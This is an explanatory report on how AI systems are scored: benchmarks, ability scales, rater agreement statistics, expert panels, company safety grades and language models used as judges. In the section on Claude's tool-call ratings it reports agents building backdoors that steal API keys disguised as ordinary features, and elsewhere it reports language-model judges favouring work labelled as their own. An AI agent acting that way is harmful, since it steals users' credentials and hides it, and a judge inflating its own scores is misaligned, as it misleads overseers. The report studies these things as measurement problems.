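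ARC Prize has the same problem. It keeps some games unpublished, and scores on those are more informative than scores on the public ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026, but its builders could study those games while designing it. Developers had also known the format of the unpublished games for months before Astra appeared. Chollet's 2019 paper calls for tests that are new to both the developer and the system, and only the individual unpublished games met that standard. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considers Astra's result impressive but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and complains that little is known about how the system works.

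Zhou and colleagues treat familiarity as one of the scales. GPT-4o estimates how unlikely a question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, and the prediction program can use this estimate. If a model succeeds mainly on common questions, memorisation is a plausible explanation. But the estimate doesn't show whether a question was in a particular company's training data. Unusual questions also tend to be demanding in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed because of unfamiliarity or difficulty.

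### Abilities borrowed from psychology

Both lists of abilities draw heavily on research into human minds, and machines' abilities may not divide up in the same way. Burnell and colleagues accept this and call their list a starting point. They expect that some human faculties won't matter for AI, and note that some systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers. They define each faculty by what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine needn't think like a person to score well.

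Zhou and colleagues started from a list that also drew on studies of animals and AI, and dropped abilities that didn't apply to text, such as processing sounds. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial list matters little as long as researchers test its predictions and keep the scales that work. It considers this approach safer than deriving the abilities from a statistical analysis, which can't detect an ability that every model in the sample shares and gives different results as new models arrive. One such analysis found three underlying abilities in language models, and another found a single general factor.

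Testing predictions is a good way to discard useless scales, but it doesn't show that the useful ones are correctly named. The demand for forming new concepts correlates closely with the demands for metacognition and logic. A scale labelled "metacognition" might therefore predict failure simply because it picks out hard questions. To separate metacognition from general difficulty, researchers would need questions that demand a lot of metacognition and little else, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge are rare in benchmarks.

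Burnell and colleagues have no testable predictions yet. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one that misreads people to do badly in complex social situations, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. Until then, an employer who learned that a system was at the 30th percentile for attention would not know which jobs not to give it.

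## Scores assigned by people

Many properties of AI systems have no good test. No benchmark measures how much harm a system could do in a particular hospital, or whether its developer would cancel a dangerous release. Organisations usually score such properties by asking people to read about the system and choose a level.

### From a description to a published level

Suppose a hospital wants to know how autonomous its triage assistant is. Someone writes a description of what the assistant does, what records it can change, and who checks its advice. Five assessors get the description and a rubric describing the kind of system that belongs at each level of autonomy. Each assessor chooses a level alone. Then they meet, explain their choices, and agree on one level, which the hospital publishes.

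Every step can change the result. If the description leaves out that nurses accept the advice without reading it, all five assessors may choose a level that is too low. If the rubric is vague, each assessor will apply their own standard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives "high quality" as an example of a vague label and recommends categories specific enough for two experts to apply independently. It also recommends adding borderline examples, especially ones the experts disagreed on at first.

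Meeting to agree on a score helps when one assessor has noticed something the others missed, but the agreed score hides disagreement. Assessors who chose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 might settle on 3, and a reader who sees only the 3 can't distinguish them from a panel that chose 3 unanimously. To find out how reliable the scoring is, researchers need the scores each assessor chose before the meeting.

### Agreement beyond chance

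The simplest measure of agreement is the share of systems that two raters put at the same level. But raters sometimes agree by chance, especially when most systems belong at one level. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It has the same formula as the Fleiss' kappa that Cihon and colleagues used for three raters, but calculates the chance agreement, $P_e$, from how often each of two raters uses each level.

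Suppose two assessors sort 20 agents into low and high autonomy:

| | B chooses low | B chooses high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses low | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| A chooses high | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 16 of the 20 agents, so the observed agreement, $P_o$, is 0.80. Each rater chooses "low" 70% of the time, so by chance they would both choose "low" for 49% of agents and both choose "high" for 9%. The agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

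Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a response included protections against conflicts of interest, but kappa was only 0.17. One annotator applied this label to three records and the other to eight, with only one record in common. Almost all of their agreement came from records where neither applied it.

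On an ordered scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. With four levels, a difference of one level earns no credit in the unweighted version, two thirds of full credit with linear weights and eight ninths with quadratic weights. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, and one more exact match would have raised the last figure to 0.87. With so few items, the raw counts are more informative than any of these kappas.

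### CSET's experiment

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), written for the research centre CSET, describes an experiment that tested whether people could apply four frameworks consistently. In two rounds, in September and December 2020, 361 respondents made 1,831 classifications. Aiken recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were members of the public in the United States, and only 13% reported high familiarity with AI.

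Each respondent used one framework to classify three to five systems from short descriptions. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit-scoring program and AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. The frameworks differed mainly in their autonomy levels and in how many axes they had:

| Framework | Autonomy levels | Other axes |
|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact |
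| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact |
| D | High, medium, low, none | Impact and seven more, such as sector, data structure and task |

Framework C's autonomy levels describe what the system does without a person. At the action level, it makes a decision and carries it out. At the decision level, it recommends an action that a person has to carry out, and at the perception level, it only flags information for a person to evaluate.

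Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had chosen. With framework C, the best of the three two-axis frameworks, five of eight systems got a consistent impact level, but only two got a consistent autonomy level. With framework D, a larger share of classifications was consistent overall (51%), but on autonomy and impact alone the share was 43%, about the same as C's 44%. Only one of D's seven systems got a consistent autonomy level. This was Caster, which predicts drug interactions for scientists to review, and 76% of respondents rated its autonomy medium, while experts had rated it low.

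The result for autonomy depends partly on the threshold. Aiken chose 65% to be confident that a true majority agreed, since the groups were small. When any majority was enough, framework C produced consistent autonomy levels for at least five systems instead of two. Respondents therefore often leaned towards the same level, but a large minority disagreed.

Impact may have been easier to score because its levels refer to recognisable harms. In CSET's *Classifying AI Systems Survey Instrument*, for example, medium impact includes financial harm and risks to network security, but the reader has to decide how much independence counts as "medium autonomy".

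Aiken concludes that descriptive labels such as "action" work better than "high, medium, low". The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Frameworks B and C produced more consistent autonomy levels than A, but they also had shorter definitions and no "none" level. B's labels are hardly more descriptive than A's. Framework C's lead over B came mainly from impact, whose levels had the same names in both.

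The evidence for a summary rubric is better. In the first round, everyone used framework A, but only half could consult a table summarising the levels while they classified. People without the table matched the experts on 43% of their classifications on average, significantly less often than people with it. But people with the table still often disagreed with each other. When they rated the autonomy of a search-and-rescue detector, only 28% of pairs agreed, compared with about 25% if everyone had picked one of the four levels at random.

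Respondents also struggled with technical axes. Their answers about data structure were no better than random for three of the seven systems. Some may have reacted to a system's reputation instead of its description. One tool only scores the quality of face images for developers, but 64% of respondents said it posed a risk to fundamental human rights, perhaps because they associated it with facial recognition.

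### Would experts agree more?

The expert classifications in CSET's study are a weak standard for judging accuracy. Usually three to five experts from CSET and an OECD working group classified each system. They sometimes disagreed, and Aiken had to combine their answers without complete knowledge of the systems. Aiken therefore considers accuracy a weaker measure than consistency.

Eleven US government employees also took the survey. They matched the experts on 58% of classifications, compared with 52% for the public. They were consistent on 57% of impact levels but only 29% of autonomy levels, so they had the same difficulty with autonomy. Only four to six of them classified each system, so these figures are rough.

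A later OECD survey on the framework that grew out of D suggests that people's answers differ partly because of how the system is described. In a presentation of the results, the OECD (2022) reports that answers were more consistent for specific applications than for generic systems. Respondents also did better on a system's social and economic context than on its data, model and task, which often require more technical information.

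Expert raters in more recent studies have agreed moderately at best, although they weren't rating whole systems on several axes. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far AI could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement was feasible in each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters), was 0.54 on automation and 0.51 on human involvement. The researchers added reviews when ratings of a task differed too much, which may have raised both figures.

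Two experts agreed less when they scored 75 skills for medical research agents in *MedSkillAudit* (2026). A skill here is a package that equips an agent for a particular job. The experts gave the same rank to 37% of the skills, with a weighted kappa of 0.27. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by more than 50 in the worst case. *MedSkillAudit* attributes this partly to the fact that judging complex skills is subjective and the experts had no calibration examples to show them what a given score looks like.

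By comparison, three researchers in Cihon and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.64 when they scored ten applications from the applications' code. Their higher agreement could be due to having the evidence in front of them or to being on the same research team. Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough for raters to agree this closely.

### INSYTE's evaluation

Porter and colleagues found that fifteen of the sixteen people who tried INSYTE thought it could be useful in their own work. The sixteenth thought it would suit regulators and standards bodies better than a software company. Participants thought INSYTE was most valuable for helping people from different fields talk about a system, and were less sure that it would help courts decide who is liable for harm.

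These results are encouraging for a communication tool, but the test of ease was lenient, because Porter and colleagues accepted "some effort" as well as "quite easy" and "easy". The two rounds also involved small groups of different people, so the improvement between them may be due to the clearer descriptions or to the second group having simpler systems.

Porter and colleagues report no test of agreement between raters, but they may have had some of the data for one. Participants sent in their finished charts and written reasons, and five kinds of system, including robotaxis and medical triage tools, had two evaluators each. Comparing the two robotaxi charts, for example, would give a first indication of reliability if both evaluators had the same vehicle in mind. Otherwise, a difference in levels might reflect a real difference between the vehicles.

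One participant found it tricky to choose between levels but "never ended up picking randomly" between neighbouring ones. This shows that the participant was confident, but two people could still have good reasons for choosing different levels. Testing agreement properly would require several teams to classify the same systems independently, using the same documents.

### The OECD AI Capability Indicators

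In June 2025 the OECD published the AI Capability Indicators, a set of expert ratings for AI as a whole on nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them.

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the experts looked for benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and judged whether each was relevant to the abilities described at a level. They then identified the highest level at which AI performed reliably. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but the higher levels often have none, so the experts estimated how AI would do there.

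The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* lists them with the systems that the experts had in mind:

| Scale | Level | Main systems considered |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Advanced vision systems |
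| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs for logistics and similar tasks |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system has this profile. Creativity is rated at level 3 because of AlphaZero, but the experts considered language models typical level 2 systems on that scale. The ratings therefore can't be used to rank systems, although the experts could apply the same scales to individual systems.

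The rule for awarding a level is also unclear. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described at a level, while the methodology chapter says AI at a given level can simulate all aspects up to that level. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models tended to make up facts and couldn't reason rigorously or learn as they went, but they met most of the other criteria, so they got a 3 instead of the 2 they would have got under the stricter rule.

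The OECD also admits that social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, that some of the abilities overlap, and that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. It acknowledges that the scales are inconsistent about how hard it will be to stop language models from making up facts. The knowledge scale puts this at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD adds that the ratings are all 2 or 3 partly because the experts put past achievements at the bottom of the scales and unsolved problems at the top.

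Neither chapter reports how closely the experts agreed with one another. Kappa would be hard to interpret anyway, because all nine ratings are 2 or 3 and much of the agreement could be due to chance.

Some of the ratings are now out of date. The experts kept language models below level 3 for problem solving because GPT-4o and an early version of o1 were too brittle. Current agents can complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, so that rating is very probably too low. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and its staff said that keeping the indicators current was a priority for the year, but the November 2024 ratings still appear to be the latest.

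Old ratings can skew studies that use them. A 2026 OECD working paper used the indicators to estimate how close AI is to having the abilities each occupation requires. A similar estimate based on the 2024 ratings would make many office jobs look less exposed to AI than they are.

### Grading companies

Experts also grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks nine of them by their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit, works to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. For the index's fourth edition, published in July, its staff used public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered, to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best.

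The reviewers could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them across reviewers and then across the six areas:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
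| Mistral | 0.33 |

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of their spread, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. They disagreed, for example, about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where some found little to evaluate and others noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

Even without the spread of the reviewers' grades, the arithmetic shows that one reviewer could easily close the gap between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but not the gap between the top two, Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose five reviewers graded an area and one of them had given Alibaba a grade one step higher, or about 0.3 points. Alibaba's score in that area would rise by 0.06 and its total by 0.01, enough to draw level with Z.ai. For OpenAI to catch Anthropic, every reviewer would have to raise OpenAI's grade by more than one step in every area.

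A stable order could still reflect a shared bias. All the reviewers worked from the same evidence, most of it public and much of it written by the companies. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. A careful but secretive company would probably get a low grade.

The scores also depend on the choice of indicators. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A reader who opposes the ban would not count a refusal to sign as a safety failing.

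### When to trust an expert score

The best argument for expert scores is that they cover properties no test can measure. The reviewers for the Index criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisory group. No benchmark could have found this, because it is a fact about the company's rules, and deciding how much it matters takes judgement. Experts can also consider how a system will be used. A model used in a bank and a school might get the same safety benchmark score for both, but an assessor could see that only the bank has someone checking the model's answers.

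Experts' judgements don't always match other evidence. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks with one based on recorded incidents. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between the rankings, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the agreement might be no better than chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, ranked first among the experts but twelfth by incidents. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts and second by incidents.

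The experts could still be right, because incident records miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and a good expert should anticipate risks that haven't caused much harm yet. But anyone who relies on the experts' ranking needs some reason to believe that it reflects real risks missing from the records, such as a history of the experts' warnings coming true.

Using more raters helps when their errors differ. If the reliability of one rater's scores is $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

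$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The two experts in *MedSkillAudit* had a single-rater reliability of 0.30. Averaging the scores of seven such raters would raise the reliability to 0.75. But that estimate of single-rater reliability is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.49. If the true value were 0.08, the average of seven raters would have a reliability of only 0.38, so an organisation should run a small trial with its own raters before deciding how many it needs.

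The trial would also show which levels people confuse, so the organisation could rewrite the rubric before scoring begins. If the organisation published each rater's initial and final levels, with the date and the version of the system, readers could judge whether a one-level difference between two systems was larger than the usual difference between two raters.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share, such as one caused by an incomplete description of the triage assistant. To catch that, the panel would need to watch the assistant in use, or at least talk to the nurses.

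## Scores generated by language models

A language model can fill in a table of scores for a hundred systems in minutes, while assembling a panel of experts takes weeks and observing a system in use can take longer. How informative the scores are depends largely on what information about the systems was in the model's input.

### Judging evidence and rating from memory

Suppose two analysts use a language model to score the autonomy of a hospital's triage assistant. One gives the model the logs of 200 cases and asks, for each case, whether a nurse reviewed the assistant's advice. The other gives the model only the product's name and asks how autonomous it is on a scale from 1 to 10. Only the first analyst's score depends on what the assistant did.

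A model that judges evidence scores a record, such as a transcript, a tool call or a test question. GPT-4o did this when it rated benchmark questions for ADeLe. The model may misread the record, but someone with access to the record can check the score. If nurses stop reviewing an AI system's advice, the new logs will show this and the score can change.

A model that rates a named product from memory relies on its training text, which may include press releases, reviews and forum posts. It has never observed the product, so its answer roughly summarizes what people have written. If the vendor calls the product "fully autonomous" and nobody has published a different account, the model will probably give it a high score. If a hospital using the product added an approval step last week, the score will stay the same. Asking a hundred times gives a better estimate of the model's typical answer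 but adds no information about the product. A web search gives the model more recent text, but the model still hasn't observed the product itself.

A short description gives the model less evidence than a log but more than a bare name. The model has some evidence to judge if the description reports what somebody observed, but if the vendor wrote it, the score may mostly reflect the vendor's choice of words. Naming the product in the description can also let its reputation affect the score. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's writing with no names, true names or false names. Claude's writing got a preference score of 60% under its own name and about 18% when labelled as Gemini's. These judges could read the text, so a name is likely to matter at least as much when the judge has little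 else to go on.

A language model's ratings from memory can still be right, because its training text may include results from good tests. But it is better to look those results up, since the original source usually gives a date and a method.

### Claude's ratings of tool calls

In the February 2026 study that also timed Claude Code's turns, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. The calls were a random sample from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude considered each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

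Risk scores range from 1, for an action that would have no consequences if it went wrong, to 10, for one that could cause substantial harm. Autonomy scores range from low, when the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, to high, when it is operating independently. Anthropic did not set strict criteria for each level because it wanted Claude to consider things its staff hadn't anticipated. It acknowledges that this makes the scores more useful for comparing actions than for interpreting individually.

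Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged their scores:

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
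| Checking a system's health at regular intervals | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Routine health checks get the same autonomy score as building backdoors. This fits the definition, which concerns how independently the agent acts, not how difficult or important the action is. The low risk score for cryptocurrency trading is harder to assess. The sums may have been small or the trades simulated, or Claude may have underestimated the danger, and there are no criteria for a 2 or a 4 to check the score against.

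Anthropic validated Claude's classifications against internal data where it could. A manual check covered the related question of whether a human was involved in each call. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent moderates messages, Claude may count the people who wrote them as involved, even though they have no control over the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

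This error could affect comparisons too. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. If it overcounted by a similar amount on both, the measured gap is about right. If complex tasks contain more stray human text, Claude would have overcounted more on them, and the true gap would be wider.

Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Internal data is an imperfect substitute, since a customer's laboratory robot may differ a good deal from anything Anthropic's staff use. The records Claude saw were also limited. They didn't show whether the trades took place, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. An agent that seems to act alone may also have a person checking its work later.

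The scores describe actions. Ranking agents would require linking separate API requests into sessions, which Anthropic has no reliable way to do. It would also require a different sample, because in this one an agent that makes a thousand small edits counts far more than an agent that makes a single payment.

### Separating a rater's habits from the thing rated

A single agreement figure, such as Cohen's kappa, doesn't show how two raters differ. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used Rasch analysis, a method that estimates each rater's strictness separately from the properties of whatever they are rating. They had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions, which ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already rated comments on the same questions. The model behind the analysis is

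$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance that a rater picks response $k$, such as "strongly agree", and $p_{k-1}$ is the chance that they pick the response just below it. $\theta$ is the comment's hatefulness, $\delta$ is the question's difficulty, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, meaning their reluctance to call a comment hateful, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to response $k$. A rater whose severity is one unit lower than another's has about 2.7 times the odds of picking the higher of two neighbouring responses.

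All nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than the median person. This tendency needn't affect a ranking if one model rates everything, because it raises all the scores. It matters when people compare the scores a model gives with a fixed threshold, or when different models rate different systems.

Severity also varied from question to question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity would predict. All the models readily applied the general label "hate speech", but most were less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. If a model's severity varied in a similar way when it rated AI systems, it might be generous on autonomy and strict on interpretability. Its profiles would then make every system look more autonomous than interpretable, even if it ranked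 the systems correctly on each axis.

Severity also varied with the target of the comment, which is a more serious problem for rankings. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their overall severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily than predicted. The difference was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. If a model were similarly lenient towards coding agents, they would rank higher regardless of their behaviour.

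Despite these differences, the models ranked the comments much as people did. Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from the models' ratings and another from people's, and the two orders had a correlation of 0.92. Model raters may therefore be more useful for broad rankings than for deciding whether a system has reached level 4.

### When models and people agree

The grading scale also affects how closely models match people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets are identical. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

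The type of task made a much larger difference. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings but 0.582 for judging summaries. The models also agreed less with each other about summaries, where their reliability as a panel was 0.573, compared with 0.944 across all tasks. The human panel's reliability for summaries was 0.930. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion", because easy tasks raise the overall figure and hide low reliability on harder ones. Rating an agent's autonomy is probably more like judging a summary than comparing two sentences, since there is often no clear right answer.

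*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) reports poor agreement when two researchers and two models rated 280 academic papers from one to three stars for relevance. Kappa was 0.310 between the two researchers, −0.008 (slightly worse than chance) between one researcher and ChatGPT, and 0.172 between the other researcher and Claude. The researchers' list of the 31 most relevant papers shared only six papers with Claude's list of 31. Two random lists of that length would share about three.

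The models weren't necessarily wrong. The researchers often read only part of a paper, and they had discussed what made a paper good, which would have helped them agree with each other. But a review based on Claude's list instead of the researchers' would have used mostly different papers.

Models did much better in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026). Two experts and a Gemini model rated how well people resolved conflicts and managed projects in conversations with AI teammates. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, and the model agreed with them about as well. In a separate test on 180 creative assignments by students, the model's total scores correlated at 0.88 with the experts' totals.

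Preparation may explain the difference. Globerson and colleagues wrote detailed rubrics and revised them wherever experts disagreed. For the conversations, the language model rated each participant statement 20 times, and a statistical model fitted to the experts' ratings turned the results into a final score. They adjusted the instructions for the creativity test on 100 other assignments. Someone who simply asks a chatbot for a score out of 10 does none of this, so the good results are not evidence that the chatbot's score is accurate.

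### Self-preference, wording and bunched scores

Researchers have often found that models prefer their own output, but a model that gives its own work high scores may simply have done good work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from quality with a task that left no trace of writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated all the sets from 1 to 7 with the source of each set hidden.

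Seven of the ten models gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's sets highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between sets. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

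The bias returned when the prompt said who had made a set. Models scored a set 0.43 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to another language model, regardless of who had made it. When the models rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the same labels raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The bias can therefore help a system on one axis and hurt it on another. It could also affect the ratings in Anthropic's study, in which Claude rated actions by agents built on Claude, if anything in the context identified the actions as its own. Transcripts may also contain stylistic clues that the lists of story elements lacked.

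Changes in wording that should make no difference can also affect scores. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, most models became less likely to call comments hateful. The change was significant for four of the nine models, all among the less capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring responses fell by nearly half. The choice of scale can also alter a model's judgements. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and found that, for Mistral 7B's ratings of open-ended answers, the agreement across scales was only 0.479.

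Some models use only a small part of the scale. On every axis, the two judges that Chae and colleagues left out, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. In Lahlou and colleagues' study, both models' ratings were less spread out than either researcher's. Bunched scores make a ranking fragile, because if most systems get a 6 or a 7, a new wording that changes one system's score by a point could move it past half the list.

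### Agreement among models

An obvious remedy is to ask several models and trust the scores on which they agree. As with human raters, this works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. If the average correlation between two models' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ models provide about as much information as

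$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

The nine models gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Errors were correlated even between models from different companies, and the strongest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

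Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may only mean that the models disagreed with most people. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in scores on ordered levels, whereas Kohli's tasks involved choosing between categories. It compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and both kinds of judge tended to score below the human raters. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading of the rubric and a tendency to avoid the top level, but the data weren't enough to distinguish between them.

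Models that rate a named system from memory are also more likely to agree with each other because they were probably trained on many of the same articles about it.

### How to check a table of model-generated scores

Suppose a language model generates a table that scores eight agents from 1 to 10 on several axes. Anyone who has the prompt and access to a few language models can check the table.

1. Repeat the scoring at least ten times with the same model and prompt, starting a new conversation each time. Record how much each score varies and how often each pair of agents changes places. Eight agents make 28 pairs, so if five pairs change places, about 18% of the order is unstable.
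2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the scores to rewrite each description twice, keeping the facts but changing the wording, length and order. Score the new versions. Then reverse the order of the axes and try a different scale.
3. Replace the names of products and companies with neutral codes, and remove details that would give them away. Score the agents again, then swap names between pairs of agents. Also ask for scores using the names alone. If a score follows the name instead of the description, it reflects the agent's reputation.
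4. Repeat the scoring with at least three models from different companies. Where they disagree by more than the repeated runs did, look for the reason in the descriptions. Don't treat agreement as confirmation.
5. Find agents with measured values on the axis, including some that should be low and some that should be high. For autonomy in use, this could be the median time between human inputs. Leave the values out of the descriptions, and prefer figures published after the models' training ended, so that the models can't have memorised them. Compare the order of the scores with the order of the measured values.

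The results should determine which score differences are large enough to rank agents by. Suppose agent A scores 7, B scores 6 and C scores 2. If repeated runs change the scores by 0.3 points but rewording changes them by 1.5, the scores don't justify ranking A above B, though they can still justify ranking both above C if the measured values also put both above C.

A measured value used to check a score has to match what the axis means. Time between human inputs is a poor check on a score for what an agent has permission to do, and the agent's approval settings would be better. Measuring more agents also makes the check stronger, because a random ranking of three agents has a one in six chance of being exactly right, while a random ranking of six has a one in 720 chance.

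If the scores put the agents in the right order but are consistently too high or too low, the measured agents can be used to correct the other agents' scores, much as Globerson and colleagues used experts' ratings. It is best to leave a few measured agents out of the correction and test it on them. If the order is wrong, rescaling won't fix it, and the remaining agents will need to be measured or assessed by experts.

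## What ordered levels can and cannot show

Even if every assessor agrees on every level and every level is right, a ranking made by adding up the levels could still be arbitrary, because someone chose the numbers that stand for the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel number their levels of generality from 0 to 5, but they could have used 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9 without changing any of the descriptions. If the second set of numbers puts a different system first, the ranking depends partly on the numbering.

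### Stevens's four types of scale

In the 1930s a British scientific committee spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensations such as loudness, and failed to agree. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the real dispute was over the word "measurement". He sorted scales into four types, according to which changes to the numbers leave their information intact:

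| Type | Permitted changes | What the numbers show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any that keep different things different | Same or different | Modality, coded 1, 2, 3 |
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Which is higher | Levels of autonomy |
| Interval | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Which differences are equal | Calendar dates |
| Ratio | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | Which ratios are equal | Minutes of work |

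Each type permits fewer changes than the one above it, so its numbers carry more information.

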